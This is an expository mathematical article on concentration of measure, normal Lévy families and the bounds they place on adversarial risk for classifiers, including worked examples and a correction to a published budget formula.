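# Normal Lévy families and the limits of robust classification in concentrated spaces

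## Adversarial examples as points near an error region

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed very slightly so that the classifier labels it wrongly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, in which a network recognises a panda in one picture but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a human. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken many of them, which raises the question of whether a robust classifier exists at all.

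One line of work tries to explain adversarial examples by the geometry of the input space. In some spaces, mostly high-dimensional ones, almost every point lies close to any set that has a noticeable share of the probability. Mathematicians call such spaces concentrated. Normal Lévy families, the best-known examples, are sequences of spaces in which this effect grows stronger with dimension at a known rate. If a classifier's errors have a noticeable share of the probability in a concentrated space, almost every input is close to an error, regardless of the classifier's architecture or training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, calls this a useful abstraction because it separates the geometry from the details of training, but adds that the geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

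### Inputs, distances and errors

The argument uses a metric probability space, which consists of a set X of possible inputs, a distance d between inputs, and a probability distribution μ from which the inputs come. For images, X could be all arrays of pixel values, d the Euclidean distance, and μ the distribution of photographs that the classifier will receive. For strings of n bits, the natural choice of d is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ.

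Two functions put labels on the inputs. The true labelling c gives the right answer for each x, and the classifier h gives its prediction. The inputs on which they disagree form the error region:

$$E = \{x \in X : h(x) \neq c(x)\}.$$

Its probability, μ(E), is the ordinary error rate.

Now let an adversary replace x by any x' within distance b of it. The number b is the adversary's budget. If the adversary's aim is to land in E, then the inputs from which this is possible are those within distance b of E, and they form the b-expansion of the error region:

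$$E_b = \{x : d(x, E) \leq b\},$$

where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define adversarial risk as the probability of this larger set:

$$\mathrm{Risk}_b(h, c) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \leq b \text{ has } h(x') \neq c(x')\right] = \mu(E_b).$$

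A budget of zero gives the ordinary error rate. The right-hand side depends on h and c only through E, so how robust a classifier can be at a given error rate depends on how slowly a set of that probability can grow as b increases. This growth is a property of the space, and geometers studied it long before anyone trained a neural network.

Robustness is the average distance d(x, E) that a random input must move to reach an error. Adversarial risk instead measures what fraction of inputs can reach an error within a fixed budget.

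This adversary is idealised. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the definitions give it full knowledge of h, c and μ, and require only that a suitable x' exists. Finding x' might take an infeasible amount of computation. High adversarial risk in this sense therefore shows that errors are close by, but a real attacker with limited time could still fail to find them.

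### One per cent of a line

For example, suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the interval from 0 to 1, with the ordinary distance between numbers. The true label is "right" from 0.5 upwards and "left" below 0.5. If the classifier puts the boundary at 0.51 instead, it errs on the interval from 0.5 to 0.51, which is 1% of the inputs.

A budget of b extends this interval by b on each side, so the adversarial risk is 0.01 + 2b until the expanded interval reaches an end of the segment.

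| Budget b | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 21% |
| 0.245 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 99% |

To put half of the inputs at risk, the adversary must be able to move them by almost a quarter of the segment's length, which is not a small change.

The location of the errors also matters. Ten separate, evenly spaced intervals of 0.1% each have the same total probability, but they expand on twenty sides at once, so half of the inputs are at risk at b = 0.0245. A single interval at one end expands on only one side, so the adversary needs b = 0.49 for the same result. On a line, then, a classifier with 1% error can be quite robust if its errors are grouped together at one end.

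In high dimensions, even the best-placed errors can be close to most points. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. For a given error rate, the average distance to the errors is greatest when they form a cap around a pole, the counterpart of the interval at the end of the segment. But in high dimensions a cap with 1% of the sphere's probability reaches almost to the equator, and almost all other points lie near the equator too. The average distance to the cap is roughly 2.33/√n, where 2.33 is the 99th percentile of the standard normal distribution. This distance is about 0.10 for n = 500 and about 0.023 for n = 10,000, compared with 0.49 for the best-placed 1% on the segment.

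Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish this sphere from a second one of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They chose this toy dataset because its geometry is known exactly. After training on 50 million points, the network misclassified none of 20 million new ones. An attack confined to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack does not always find the nearest error, so the true average may be lower than 0.18.

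### Three conditions for success

So far, we have said that the adversary succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the changed input. Much of the literature uses a different condition, and the difference occasionally matters a great deal. Diochnos and colleagues grouped the definitions by what each one compares to the new prediction h(x').

| Definition | The adversary succeeds if | h(x') differs from |
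|---|---|---|
| Error-region | h(x') ≠ c(x') | the true label of the changed input |
| Prediction-change | h(x') ≠ h(x) | the prediction for the original input |
| Corrupted-instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original input |

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change condition, which doesn't involve a true label. The corrupted-instance condition treats x' as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier must recover the true label of x. This condition is common in work on practical attacks. For example, *SDM* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating robustness, counts an attack as successful when the highest-scoring class differs from the original input's true label. The three-way division is still in use, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines a robustness measure for each condition.

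The error-region and corrupted-instance conditions agree exactly when no change within the budget alters the true label, because then c(x') = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this truth proximity. For the prediction-change condition to agree as well, the classifier must also be right about the original input. Both assumptions are often reasonable for images. A change too small for a person to notice should not stop an image of a panda from showing a panda, and good classifiers are right most of the time. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, conclude that the three conditions tend to be nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes.

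The three definitions give clearly different risks when the classifier is perfect. On the same segment with a budget of 0.1, the classifier with its boundary at 0.51 has an error-region risk of 21% and the other two risks are 20%, so the choice of definition hardly matters. If the boundary moves to exactly 0.5, the true boundary, the error-region risk falls to zero because the error region is empty. The other two risks stay at 20%, because inputs within 0.1 of the boundary can still cross it. When they cross, their true label changes and the classifier correctly changes its answer, but this still counts as a success for the adversary under those two definitions.

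The error-region risk drops to zero abruptly. It is 20.01% when the boundary is at 0.5001 and zero only when the boundary is at exactly 0.5. Impossibility results under the error-region definition therefore always start from a classifier that makes some mistakes. The smallest initial error allowed is an important part of each theorem.

The error-region definition can also be the stricter one, as an example from Diochnos and colleagues shows. The inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the true label is positive when every bit in some chosen subset is 1. The learner, a textbook algorithm called FIND-S, starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1, and drops a bit from the rule when a positive example has a 0 there. If the chosen subset has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive. A training set of 7,232 strings will almost certainly contain no positive examples, so the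 learner keeps its initial rule, which is wrong about one time in a million.

To change this classifier's prediction, an adversary usually has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 changes. The classifier therefore looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance measures. But the adversary can make it wrong with about 10 changes, by switching on only the zeros among the 20 bits that determine the true label. The true label then becomes positive, while the classifier still predicts negative. Only the error-region measure counts this mistake, so the other two overstate the distance to a mistake by a factor of about five for targets of this sort.

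*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019), by the same group, therefore describes the error-region and corrupted-instance notions as incomparable once the budget is large enough to change true labels. Some authors avoid the problem by building truth proximity into the definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it preserves the true label and the classifier misclassifies the new input. Under that rule, too, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

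The argument for using the error-region definition by default is that it alone guarantees a misclassified input in every setting. It also makes adversarial risk equal to the probability of the expanded error region, which the geometric argument requires. The definition is hard to apply in practice because an experimenter usually has no independent way to learn c(x'), the correct label of the altered image, and uses the original image's label instead. Diochnos and colleagues accept this substitution as a way to estimate the risk but keep it separate from the definition.

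### The proofs of 2018

The subject took shape within a single year, through separate proofs for three spaces. Gilmer and colleagues treated the sphere, and showed that if a model misclassifies a fixed fraction of it, the average distance to the nearest error is of order 1/√n. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, considered images that a generative model produces from a latent input, a random Gaussian vector with d coordinates. They used the prediction-change condition, and showed that if the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class has more than half of the probability, then over 80% of the images have another image within distance 2L that receives a different prediction. By comparison, a typical image, after normalisation, has length at least √(d − 1). Diochnos and colleagues took the Boolean cube, the set of all strings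 of n bits, with uniform probability. An adversary can raise the error from 1% to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. All three proofs rest on isoperimetric inequalities, theorems that identify which sets of a given probability expand the least. Mahloujifar and colleagues then generalised the argument to any space with concentration, the property that every set with at least half of the probability has a small expansion that covers almost everything. Any proof of concentration is enough, even if the sets that expand the least are not known exactly. The general bounds have worse constants than the three originals but the same dependence on dimension, and they apply to many more spaces. Mahloujifar and colleagues left to future work the question of whether the space of natural images is one of them.

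## The concentration function and normal Lévy families

A bound on adversarial risk that holds for every classifier has to hold for every possible error region, including the one that expands most slowly. The concentration function describes this worst case. Ledoux (2001), in *The Concentration of Measure Phenomenon*, a monograph on the subject, defines it as

$$\alpha(b) = \sup\{\,1 - \mu(A_b) : A \subseteq X,\ \mu(A) \geq 1/2\,\}.$$

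To find α(b), take every set A that has at least half of the probability, expand each one by b, and see how much probability remains outside. The largest remainder is α(b). If α(0.1) = 0.001, for example, then 99.9% of all inputs lie within 0.1 of A, whichever half of the space A happens to be. (Ledoux's expansions leave out points at distance exactly b, while Mahloujifar and colleagues include them. The two versions of α can differ only at values of b where α jumps.)

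The concentration function α(b) is never above 1/2 and does not increase as b grows. It also tends to zero in every metric probability space, concentrated or not. For any ε below 1/2, some ball of radius r holds all but a fraction ε of the probability. Every set A with at least half of the probability must meet this ball, so every point of the ball is within 2r of A, and α(2r) is at most ε. A space is concentrated when α is already close to zero at distances much smaller than the usual distance between two inputs.

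The sphere of radius 1 in n + 1 dimensions is a good example. If d is the distance along the surface, Ledoux shows that

$$\alpha(b) \leq e^{-(n-1)b^2/2}.$$

For n = 10,001, this leaves at most 1.2% of the sphere outside the expansion at b = 0.03, and less than 0.0004% at b = 0.05. For comparison, opposite points of the sphere are π apart.

### Starting from less than half

Error regions usually have much less than half of the probability, so a definition that starts from one half may look unhelpful. A short lemma in Ledoux extends it to smaller sets:

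$$\text{if } \mu(A) > \alpha(b_0), \text{ then } \mu(A_{b_0+b}) \geq 1 - \alpha(b) \text{ for every } b > 0.$$

The proof is easiest with Ledoux's open expansions. Let B be the complement of the b₀-expansion of A. Every point of B is at least b₀ away from A, so A lies outside the b₀-expansion of B. If B had probability at least 1/2, its b₀-expansion would leave out probability at most α(b₀), so A would have probability at most α(b₀), which contradicts the assumption. So B has probability less than 1/2, and the b₀-expansion of A has probability more than 1/2. Expanding that set by a further b then leaves out probability at most α(b).

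Expanding the set by b₀ therefore brings it to more than one half, and expanding it by a further b brings it to almost all the probability. On the sphere with n = 10,001, α(0.031) is below 1%, so a set with 1% of the probability passes one half after an expansion of 0.031 and passes 99% after another 0.031. If a set is no larger than α(b₀), the lemma does not bound the size of its b₀-expansion.

Ledoux points out that, because of this lemma, any other starting probability in the definition would lead to essentially the same concept. He uses one half because it connects sets to medians, which gives a second way to describe concentration.

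### Functions that stay near their median

A function f from X to the real numbers is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y, so that its value never changes by more than the distance moved. A number m is a median of f if f is at most m with probability at least one half, and also at least m with probability at least one half. In a space with concentration function α, every 1-Lipschitz function with median m satisfies

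$$\Pr[f > m + b] \leq \alpha(b) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[|f - m| > b] \leq 2\alpha(b).$$

To prove this, let A be the set where f ≤ m, which has probability at least 1/2. At any point within b of A, f is at most m + b, because f cannot rise by more than the distance moved. The points where f > m + b therefore lie outside the b-expansion of A, so their probability is at most α(b). The same argument applied to −f gives the same bound for the points where f < m − b, and adding the two bounds gives the second inequality.

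The converse also holds, so the statements about sets and functions are equivalent. Let A be any set with probability at least 1/2, and let f(x) = d(x, A). Then f is 1-Lipschitz, and zero is a median because f is zero on A and never negative. Also, f > b exactly outside the b-expansion of A. So if every 1-Lipschitz function exceeds its median by more than b with probability at most a(b), then α(b) ≤ a(b). For an L-Lipschitz function, the same bounds hold with α(b/L) in place of α(b).

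The number of ones in a string of 10,000 random bits is 1-Lipschitz for the Hamming distance, because changing one bit changes the count by 1. For strings of n random bits, with distance counted in bits, Ledoux gives the bound α(b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n). At b = 200 this is e⁻⁸, so although the count can be anything from 0 to 10,000, fewer than 0.07% of strings have a count more than 200 away from 5,000. Elementary probability theory gives the same kind of result for sums, but the concentration bound applies to every 1-Lipschitz function of the string. Ledoux credits Vitali Milman with seeing the importance of this extension.

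The distance d(x, E) to an error region E is one of these functions. If μ(E) > α(b), its median is at most b. Otherwise, because the distance is zero on E, the function would fall more than b below its median on a set of probability greater than α(b). This restates the first stage of the lemma in terms of the typical distance to a mistake.

Ledoux also derives a bound on how far apart two sets can be. If every point of A is at least D from every point of B, then μ(A)μ(B) ≤ 4α(D/2). On the sphere with n = 10,001, two sets that each have 10% of the probability must come within 0.07 of each other.

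Concentration limits how far a function strays from its median but doesn't determine the median, which must be calculated separately. *Metric and Mixing Sufficient Conditions for Concentration of Measure* notes that in normal Lévy families, concentration around the mean is equivalent to concentration around the median, up to a change of constants.

### Lévy families

To express the idea that concentration becomes stronger with dimension, mathematicians take a sequence of spaces, such as the spheres of dimension 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare their concentration functions α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on. Let Dₙ be the diameter of the n-th space, the largest distance between any two of its points. Ledoux calls the sequence a Lévy family if, for every fixed fraction r > 0,

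$$\alpha_n(r D_n) \to 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty.$$

For example, an expansion by 1% of the diameter must eventually turn every half of the space into almost all of it. The definition sets no speed for this. A normal Lévy family has a definite rate:

$$\alpha_n(b) \leq k_1 e^{-k_2 n b^2},$$

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. Ledoux assumes that the diameters are at least 1, so every normal Lévy family is also a Lévy family. The unit spheres qualify with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1/4, since n − 1 is at least n/2 from n = 2 onwards. With suitably scaled distances, the list in Mahloujifar and colleagues also includes Gaussian distributions, the solid cube and ball, strings with independent coordinates, rotation matrices, and permutations.

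Other definitions of a Lévy family are in use. *mm-Spaces and group actions* leaves out the diameter and requires αₙ(b) to tend to zero at each fixed b. *Coarse Ricci curvature on the space of probability measures* (2013) instead uses Gromov's observable diameter, which is the length of the shortest interval containing nearly all the values of a 1-Lipschitz function, maximized over all such functions. For the unit sphere, the observable diameter is of order 1/√n, although the ordinary diameter is π. An observer who could see the sphere only through 1-Lipschitz functions, and who missed events of very small probability, would mistake a high-dimensional sphere for a single point. *Metric measure geometry* (2014) makes this exact with a suitable notion of distance between spaces, under which a sequence is a Lévy family if and only if it converges to a one-point space.

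Leaving out the diameter can change which sequences qualify. Segments of length 1/n trivially satisfy the version without the diameter, because all their points eventually lie within any fixed distance b of each other. They fail Ledoux's version because, for every n, expanding a set that covers half the segment by 10% of the segment's length leaves up to 40% of the segment outside.

### Gaussian and exponential decay

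The square in the exponent of a normal Lévy family matters because it makes the bound on α(b) shrink much faster when b is large. Ledoux calls concentration normal when α(b) is at most C exp(−cb²), which decays like a Gaussian tail, and exponential when the bound is only C exp(−cb).

Suppose one family has the bound exp(−nb²) and another has exp(−√n·b). Both bounds start to fall noticeably when b is around 1/√n. The table gives the distance, in multiples of 1/√n, at which each bound reaches a given value.

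| Probability left outside | Gaussian decay | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| One in 10¹² | 5.3 | 27.6 |

By the lemma for small sets, these distances also show how far a small set must expand before its measure can exceed one half. The exponential bound roughly doubles the distance for an error rate of 1% and makes it five times as large for an error rate of one in 10¹², so the type of decay matters most for very accurate classifiers.

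Expander graphs show exponential concentration. In these graphs every vertex has the same small number of neighbours, but the graph remains well connected as it grows. Ledoux bounds α by a quantity that falls exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that does not depend on the size of the graph. The diameter must grow as vertices are added, so any fixed fraction of it is eventually a large number of steps, and expanders are therefore a Lévy family. Ledoux proves a similar exponential bound for certain curved spaces and notes that the families it produces are usually not normal.

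### From Lévy to Ledoux

Paul Lévy noticed that the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere implies what we now call concentration. Mahloujifar and colleagues credit a 1951 work of his, while *On amenability and groups of measurable maps* (2017) cites one from 1922. His proof was incomplete, and according to *mm-Spaces and group actions*, Mikhail Gromov made it rigorous much later. Lévy also had the version for functions, in which a function that changes little over short distances on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant on almost all of it.

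Milman turned this observation into a general method in the early 1970s. He used concentration on spheres to give a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem that every symmetric convex body of high enough dimension has a slice that is almost an ellipsoid. Ledoux treats this proof as the starting point of the subject. Amir and Milman introduced the concentration function in 1980. Gromov and Milman then defined Lévy families in 1983 and used them to prove fixed-point theorems, which show that certain large groups of transformations must leave some point of a compact space fixed. Milman and Schechtman collected the theory in their 1986 lecture notes. Ledoux drew on these notes for his monograph, and on Michel Talagrand's later work on spaces with many independent coordinates.

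Ledoux writes that he usually obtains the correct orders of magnitude but almost never discusses sharp constants. Geometers often need to know only that a distance is of order 1/√n, but someone studying adversarial examples also needs the constant factor to decide whether a change to an image is visible.

### The scale of distance

The same normal Lévy family can appear in the literature with two bounds that look contradictory. Mahloujifar and colleagues write the bound as exp(−k₂nb²) and conclude that an adversary needs a budget of order 1/√n, which shrinks as the dimension n grows. The same three researchers, cited as Diochnos and colleagues, write it as exp(−k₂b²/n) in their paper on PAC learning, where the budget is of order √n and increases with the dimension.

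The difference is only in the unit of distance. In the first version, typical distances between inputs are about 1. In the second, they are about n. If b is a distance in the first version, the same distance in the second is B = nb, and

$$n b^2 = n\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{B^2}{n}.$$

The budget b = c/√n becomes B = c√n, and the adversary makes exactly the same change to the input.

The earlier attack that flips 117 of 10,000 random bits illustrates both versions. Its budget is 117, or 1.17√n, if distance is the number of differing bits, and 0.0117, or 1.17/√n, if distance is the fraction of differing bits.

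A third scaling is also common. A standard Gaussian vector with n coordinates has length about √n, and Ledoux gives the bound α(b) ≤ exp(−b²/2), which does not depend on n, so the necessary budget is constant. The table compares the three scalings, and c in the table depends on the error rate and on the constants of the family.

| Typical distance between inputs | Form of the bound | Budget | Budget divided by typical distance |
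|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | exp(−k₂nb²) | c/√n | c/√n |
| About √n | exp(−k₂b²) | c | c/√n |
| About n | exp(−k₂b²/n) | c√n | c/√n |

Only the last column keeps its meaning when the units change. In these theorems, a budget is small if it is small compared with typical distances. A budget of 0.01 lets the adversary replace any input with any other in a space where all inputs lie within 0.01 of each other, whereas a budget of 100 is only 1% of the greatest possible distance between strings of 10,000 bits.

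The choice of scale also affects the definition of a Lévy family. On a sphere of radius R, the bound becomes exp(−(n−1)b²/2R²). For fixed b, this tends to zero only if R grows more slowly than √n, the condition Ledoux states for spheres of varying radius. If b is a fixed fraction of the diameter, R cancels, so the radius does not affect concentration.

### Three spaces without concentration

On the segment from 0 to 1 with uniform probability, the half that expands most slowly is the one at an end. The half from 0 to 0.5 expands to 0.5 + b, so

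$$\alpha(b) = \tfrac12 - b \quad\text{for } 0 \leq b \leq \tfrac12.$$

No other set that fills half the segment has a smaller expansion. If the expansion of a set A misses some point z, then it has added a stretch of length b between z and the nearest part of A. Every set therefore gains at least b until it covers the segment. The lemma for small sets is exact here. An error region of 1% exceeds α(b₀) only when b₀ is above 0.49, the same value the earlier calculation gave for errors at one end of the segment.

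A space can have many points and still not concentrate, as the cycle graph shows. Its n vertices form a ring, each joined to its two neighbours, and the distance between two vertices is the number of steps along the shorter way round. Let n be even and all vertices equally likely. An arc with half of the vertices gains one vertex at each end per step, so α(b) = 1/2 − 2b/n until the arc covers the ring. The diameter is n/2, so at a fraction r of the diameter α is 1/2 − r, as on the segment. This value does not depend on n, so cycles of increasing size are not a Lévy family.

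Expanding a set by 10% of the diameter has very different effects on a ring of 1,000 vertices and on the space of 1,000-bit strings. On the ring, this distance is 50 steps, and the half that grows least goes from 500 vertices to 600, which still leaves out 40%. For the strings, the distance is 100 bits, and expanding any half leaves out at most e⁻²⁰ of the space, or about two in a billion. Each string has 1,000 neighbors, one for each bit that can change, while each vertex on the ring has only two.

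The third example works in any number of dimensions. Let the inputs form two clusters, each with probability 1/2, with every point of one at least g away from every point of the other. If A is one of the clusters, then for b < g its expansion contains no point of the other, so α(b) = 1/2. The function that is 0 on one cluster and g on the other is 1-Lipschitz, but its values do not concentrate around any single number. A classifier that is wrong on all of one cluster and right on all of the other has an error rate of 50%, and its adversarial risk is also 50% for every budget below g.

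The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have this form if each has half of the probability. Their radii differ by 0.3, so g = 0.3. In 500 dimensions each sphere is strongly concentrated on its own, but for the two together α stays at 1/2 until b reaches 0.3. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the network's nearest error was still less than 0.3, because some errors were on that sphere and their neighborhoods expanded within it. A gap between clusters only prevents errors in one cluster from reaching the other.

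Unequal clusters have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If an isolated cluster has 1% of the probability, α(b) is at least 0.01 until b reaches the gap, even if the other 99% of the space is perfectly concentrated. For budgets smaller than the gap, the lemma gives no guarantee about an error region of 1% or less, since the errors might fill the isolated cluster, which has no other inputs nearby.

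## From concentration to adversarial risk

The lemma for small sets becomes a statement about classifiers when the small set is an error region. Suppose a classifier h has error rate ε = μ(E), and two budgets b₁ and b₂ satisfy

$$\varepsilon > \alpha(b_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \geq \alpha(b_2).$$

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk is then at least 1/2 at budget b₁ and at least 1 − γ at budget b₁ + b₂. The only other condition on the classifier and the true labels is that the error region and its expansions have well-defined probabilities.

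### The proof in two steps

The proof is the same as the lemma's, with the error region E as the small set. If the b₁-expansion of E had probability below 1/2, the set S of inputs outside that expansion would have probability above 1/2. The b₁-expansion of S would then have probability above 1 − ε, so it would overlap E. This is a contradiction, because every point of S is more than b₁ away from E.

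The distance from x to S is an infimum, so it can equal b₁ even if every point of S is slightly further away, and then there is no contradiction yet. We can fix this by expanding E by b₁ + δ instead, with δ so small that the expansion still has probability below 1/2. By the same reasoning, some error lies within b₁ of the new complement. The complement therefore contains a point less than b₁ + δ from an error, which is impossible. The published theorem has "more than half" where this argument gives only "at least half", but "at least half" is enough for the second step.

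In the second step, a further expansion by b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂), and therefore at most γ:

$$\mathrm{Risk}_{b_1+b_2}(h,c) = \mu(E_{b_1+b_2}) \geq 1 - \gamma.$$

The first step also implies that a defender can keep adversarial risk below one half at budget b only if the classifier's error rate is at most α(b). On the sphere with n = 10,001 and b = 0.05, the error rate must be below 0.0004%.

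The two steps together give a tight bound on the segment from 0 to 1. Since α(b) = 1/2 − b there, for ε = γ = 1% the theorem requires b₁ just above 0.49 and b₂ = 0.49, for a total just above 0.98. If the errors fill the interval from 0 to 0.01, reaching 99% of the segment takes a budget of exactly 0.98.

For most spaces nobody has an exact formula for α, but any upper bound on α can replace it in both conditions, though the budget is then larger than necessary. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) points out that the theorem is useful only to someone who knows something about α, and that there was no known way to measure α for an arbitrary space.

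### The budget in a Lévy family

In any Lévy family, a fixed error rate ε leads to adversarial risk close to 1 as n grows. For any fixed fraction r of the diameter Dₙ, however small, the concentration function at rDₙ eventually falls below both ε and γ. From then on, an adversary with a budget of 2rDₙ can raise the risk to at least 1 − γ.

In a normal Lévy family, the condition ε > α(b₁) certainly holds if ε > k₁exp(−k₂nb₁²). Taking logarithms turns this into

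$$b_1 > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)}{k_2 n}}.$$

In the same way, b₂ = √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)) brings α(b₂) down to γ or less. Adding the two budgets shows that the adversarial risk is at least 1 − γ whenever

$$b > \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2 n}}.$$

Both ε and γ must be below k₁ so that the logarithms are positive. The first root is the part of the budget needed for growth from ε to one half, and the second is the part needed for growth from one half to 1 − γ. If ε and γ stay fixed, the budget is of order 1/√n when distances are scaled so that typical ones are about 1. The necessary budget still tends to zero if ε and γ shrink as n grows, as long as they shrink more slowly than every exponential in n.

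### An error in the published formula

The formula that Mahloujifar and colleagues print is different. In the full version of their paper, from November 2018, part 2 of Theorem 3.7 gives the condition for risk 1 − γ as

$$b > \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon) + \ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2 n}},$$

with a single root over the sum. The AAAI conference version, in which Mahloujifar and colleagues number the theorem 3.6 and omit the proof, has the same formula.

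The proof in the full version sets aside b₂ as above and relies on the remainder, b − b₂, being more than √(ln(k₁/ε)/(k₂n)). This follows only if b is more than the sum of the two roots. The printed budget is instead the root of a sum, which is smaller than the sum of the roots whenever both terms are positive (√(9 + 16) is 5, while √9 + √16 is 7), so it can leave too little for the first step.

A Gaussian example shows that the printed condition is false. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian vectors, for which α(b) is at most ½exp(−b²/2), so k₁ = 1/2 and 1/2 replaces k₂n. (Dividing all distances by √n turns these spaces into a normal Lévy family with k₂ = 1/2 and changes nothing else.) Let the classifier err exactly when the first coordinate is below −2.326, which has probability 1%. For ε = γ = 1%, the printed budget is √(4 ln 50), or about 3.96. Expanding the error region by this distance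 moves its edge from −2.326 to 1.63, and a standard normal variable is below 1.63 only about 95% of the time, not the 99% stated in the theorem. The error depends only on the first coordinate, so the example works in every dimension.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller probabilities, always with ε = γ and a half-space as the error region.

| ε and γ | Printed budget | Probability it leaves outside | Budget the half-space needs | Sum of the two roots |
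|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.96 | 5.2% | 4.65 | 5.59 |
| 0.01% | 5.84 | 1.7% | 7.44 | 8.25 |
| One in a million | 7.25 | 0.6% | 9.51 | 10.25 |

The printed formula gets worse as γ shrinks. In the last row it leaves out about 6,000 times as much probability as it should. The sum of the two roots is always large enough. It exceeds the value required for the half-space only because ½exp(−b²/2) overestimates α.

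The dependence on n is unaffected. The sum of two roots is never more than √2 times the root of the sum, so anyone who prefers a single root can have a correct one by halving k₂. There is also a setting where a single root is valid as it stands. For inputs with n independent coordinates under the Hamming distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues quote an inequality of Talagrand,

$$\mu(A_b) \geq 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(A)},$$

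which bounds the expansion of a small set directly, without stopping at one half. For a set of probability ε, the right-hand side reaches 1 − γ at b = √(n ln(1/(εγ))).

Both formulas have since appeared elsewhere. Diochnos and colleagues restate the result with two roots in their paper on PAC learning and attribute it to the earlier paper without mentioning the change. Liu and Wittek (2019) use the single root in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*. Their proof divides the budget into two parts, but the final formula corresponds to adding the squares of the parts instead of the parts themselves. Their bound still shrinks with dimension at the correct rate, but its numerical factor is too small.

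### The average perturbation

Adversarial risk fixes one budget for all inputs. An adversary might instead change some inputs a lot and others little, and care only about the average change. Mahloujifar and colleagues define target-error robustness, Rob_ρ, as the smallest average change that raises the error rate to ρ. The adversary chooses a set of inputs with probability at least ρ, moves each to its nearest error and leaves the rest alone. The average is over all inputs, including those left unchanged. For ρ = 1, this is the ordinary robustness, the average of d(x, E).

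The cheapest inputs to move are those already closest to an error. If the ℓ-expansion of E has probability exactly ρ, the adversary should therefore move the inputs in this expansion. To find the average cost, note that an input at distance t from E costs t, and that t is also the length of the range of distances z at which the input is still outside E_z. At each z below ℓ, the inputs that belong to the ℓ-expansion but not yet to the z-expansion have probability ρ − Risk_z. Adding this up over all z gives

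$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho = \int_0^{\ell} (\rho - \mathrm{Risk}_z)\, dz.$$

Lower bounds on adversarial risk therefore become upper bounds on the average change. Suppose ε > α(b₁) and α(b₂) ≤ 1 − ρ, and let ℓ be b₁ + b₂. The risk at this distance is at least ρ, and raising the error rate to ρ cannot cost more than raising it further. Up to distance b₁, the risk is at least ε, so the integrand is at most 1 − ε. At distance b₁ + t the risk is at least 1 − α(t), so the integrand is at most α(t). The result is

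$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho \leq (1-\varepsilon)\, b_1 + \int_0^{b_2} \alpha(t)\, dt.$$

In a normal Lévy family, letting b₂ grow without limit gives a bound on the average distance to an error:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_1 \leq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)} + k_1\sqrt{\pi}/2}{\sqrt{k_2 n}}.$$

For a fixed error rate, this is again of order 1/√n, so the adversary doesn't need a few very large changes to cause errors on the last inputs.

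The Gaussian half-space with 1% errors shows how tight the bound is. Raising the error rate to 50% requires an average change of 0.77, because half of the inputs are left unchanged or were already wrong. Raising it to 100% requires 2.33. The theorem gives 2.70 for the 100% case, even with the exact concentration function. Its figure is too high because the proof treats the risk as 1% until the budget reaches 2.33, when the risk actually climbs steadily to one half over that distance.

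### When only the prediction has to change

An appendix to the full paper gives a version for the prediction-change condition, which uses the sizes of the predicted classes instead of the error rate. Suppose the classifier assigns no label to more than 1 − η of the inputs, where η ≤ 1/2. If α(b₁) < η/2 and α(b₂) ≤ γ/2, then an adversary with budget b₁ + b₂ can change the prediction on at least 1 − γ of the inputs.

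The proof divides the labels into two groups so that the smaller group covers more than η/2 of the inputs and at most half. This is always possible. If one label covers at least half of the inputs, the remaining labels together cover at least η. If no label covers half, some combination of labels covers between a third and a half.

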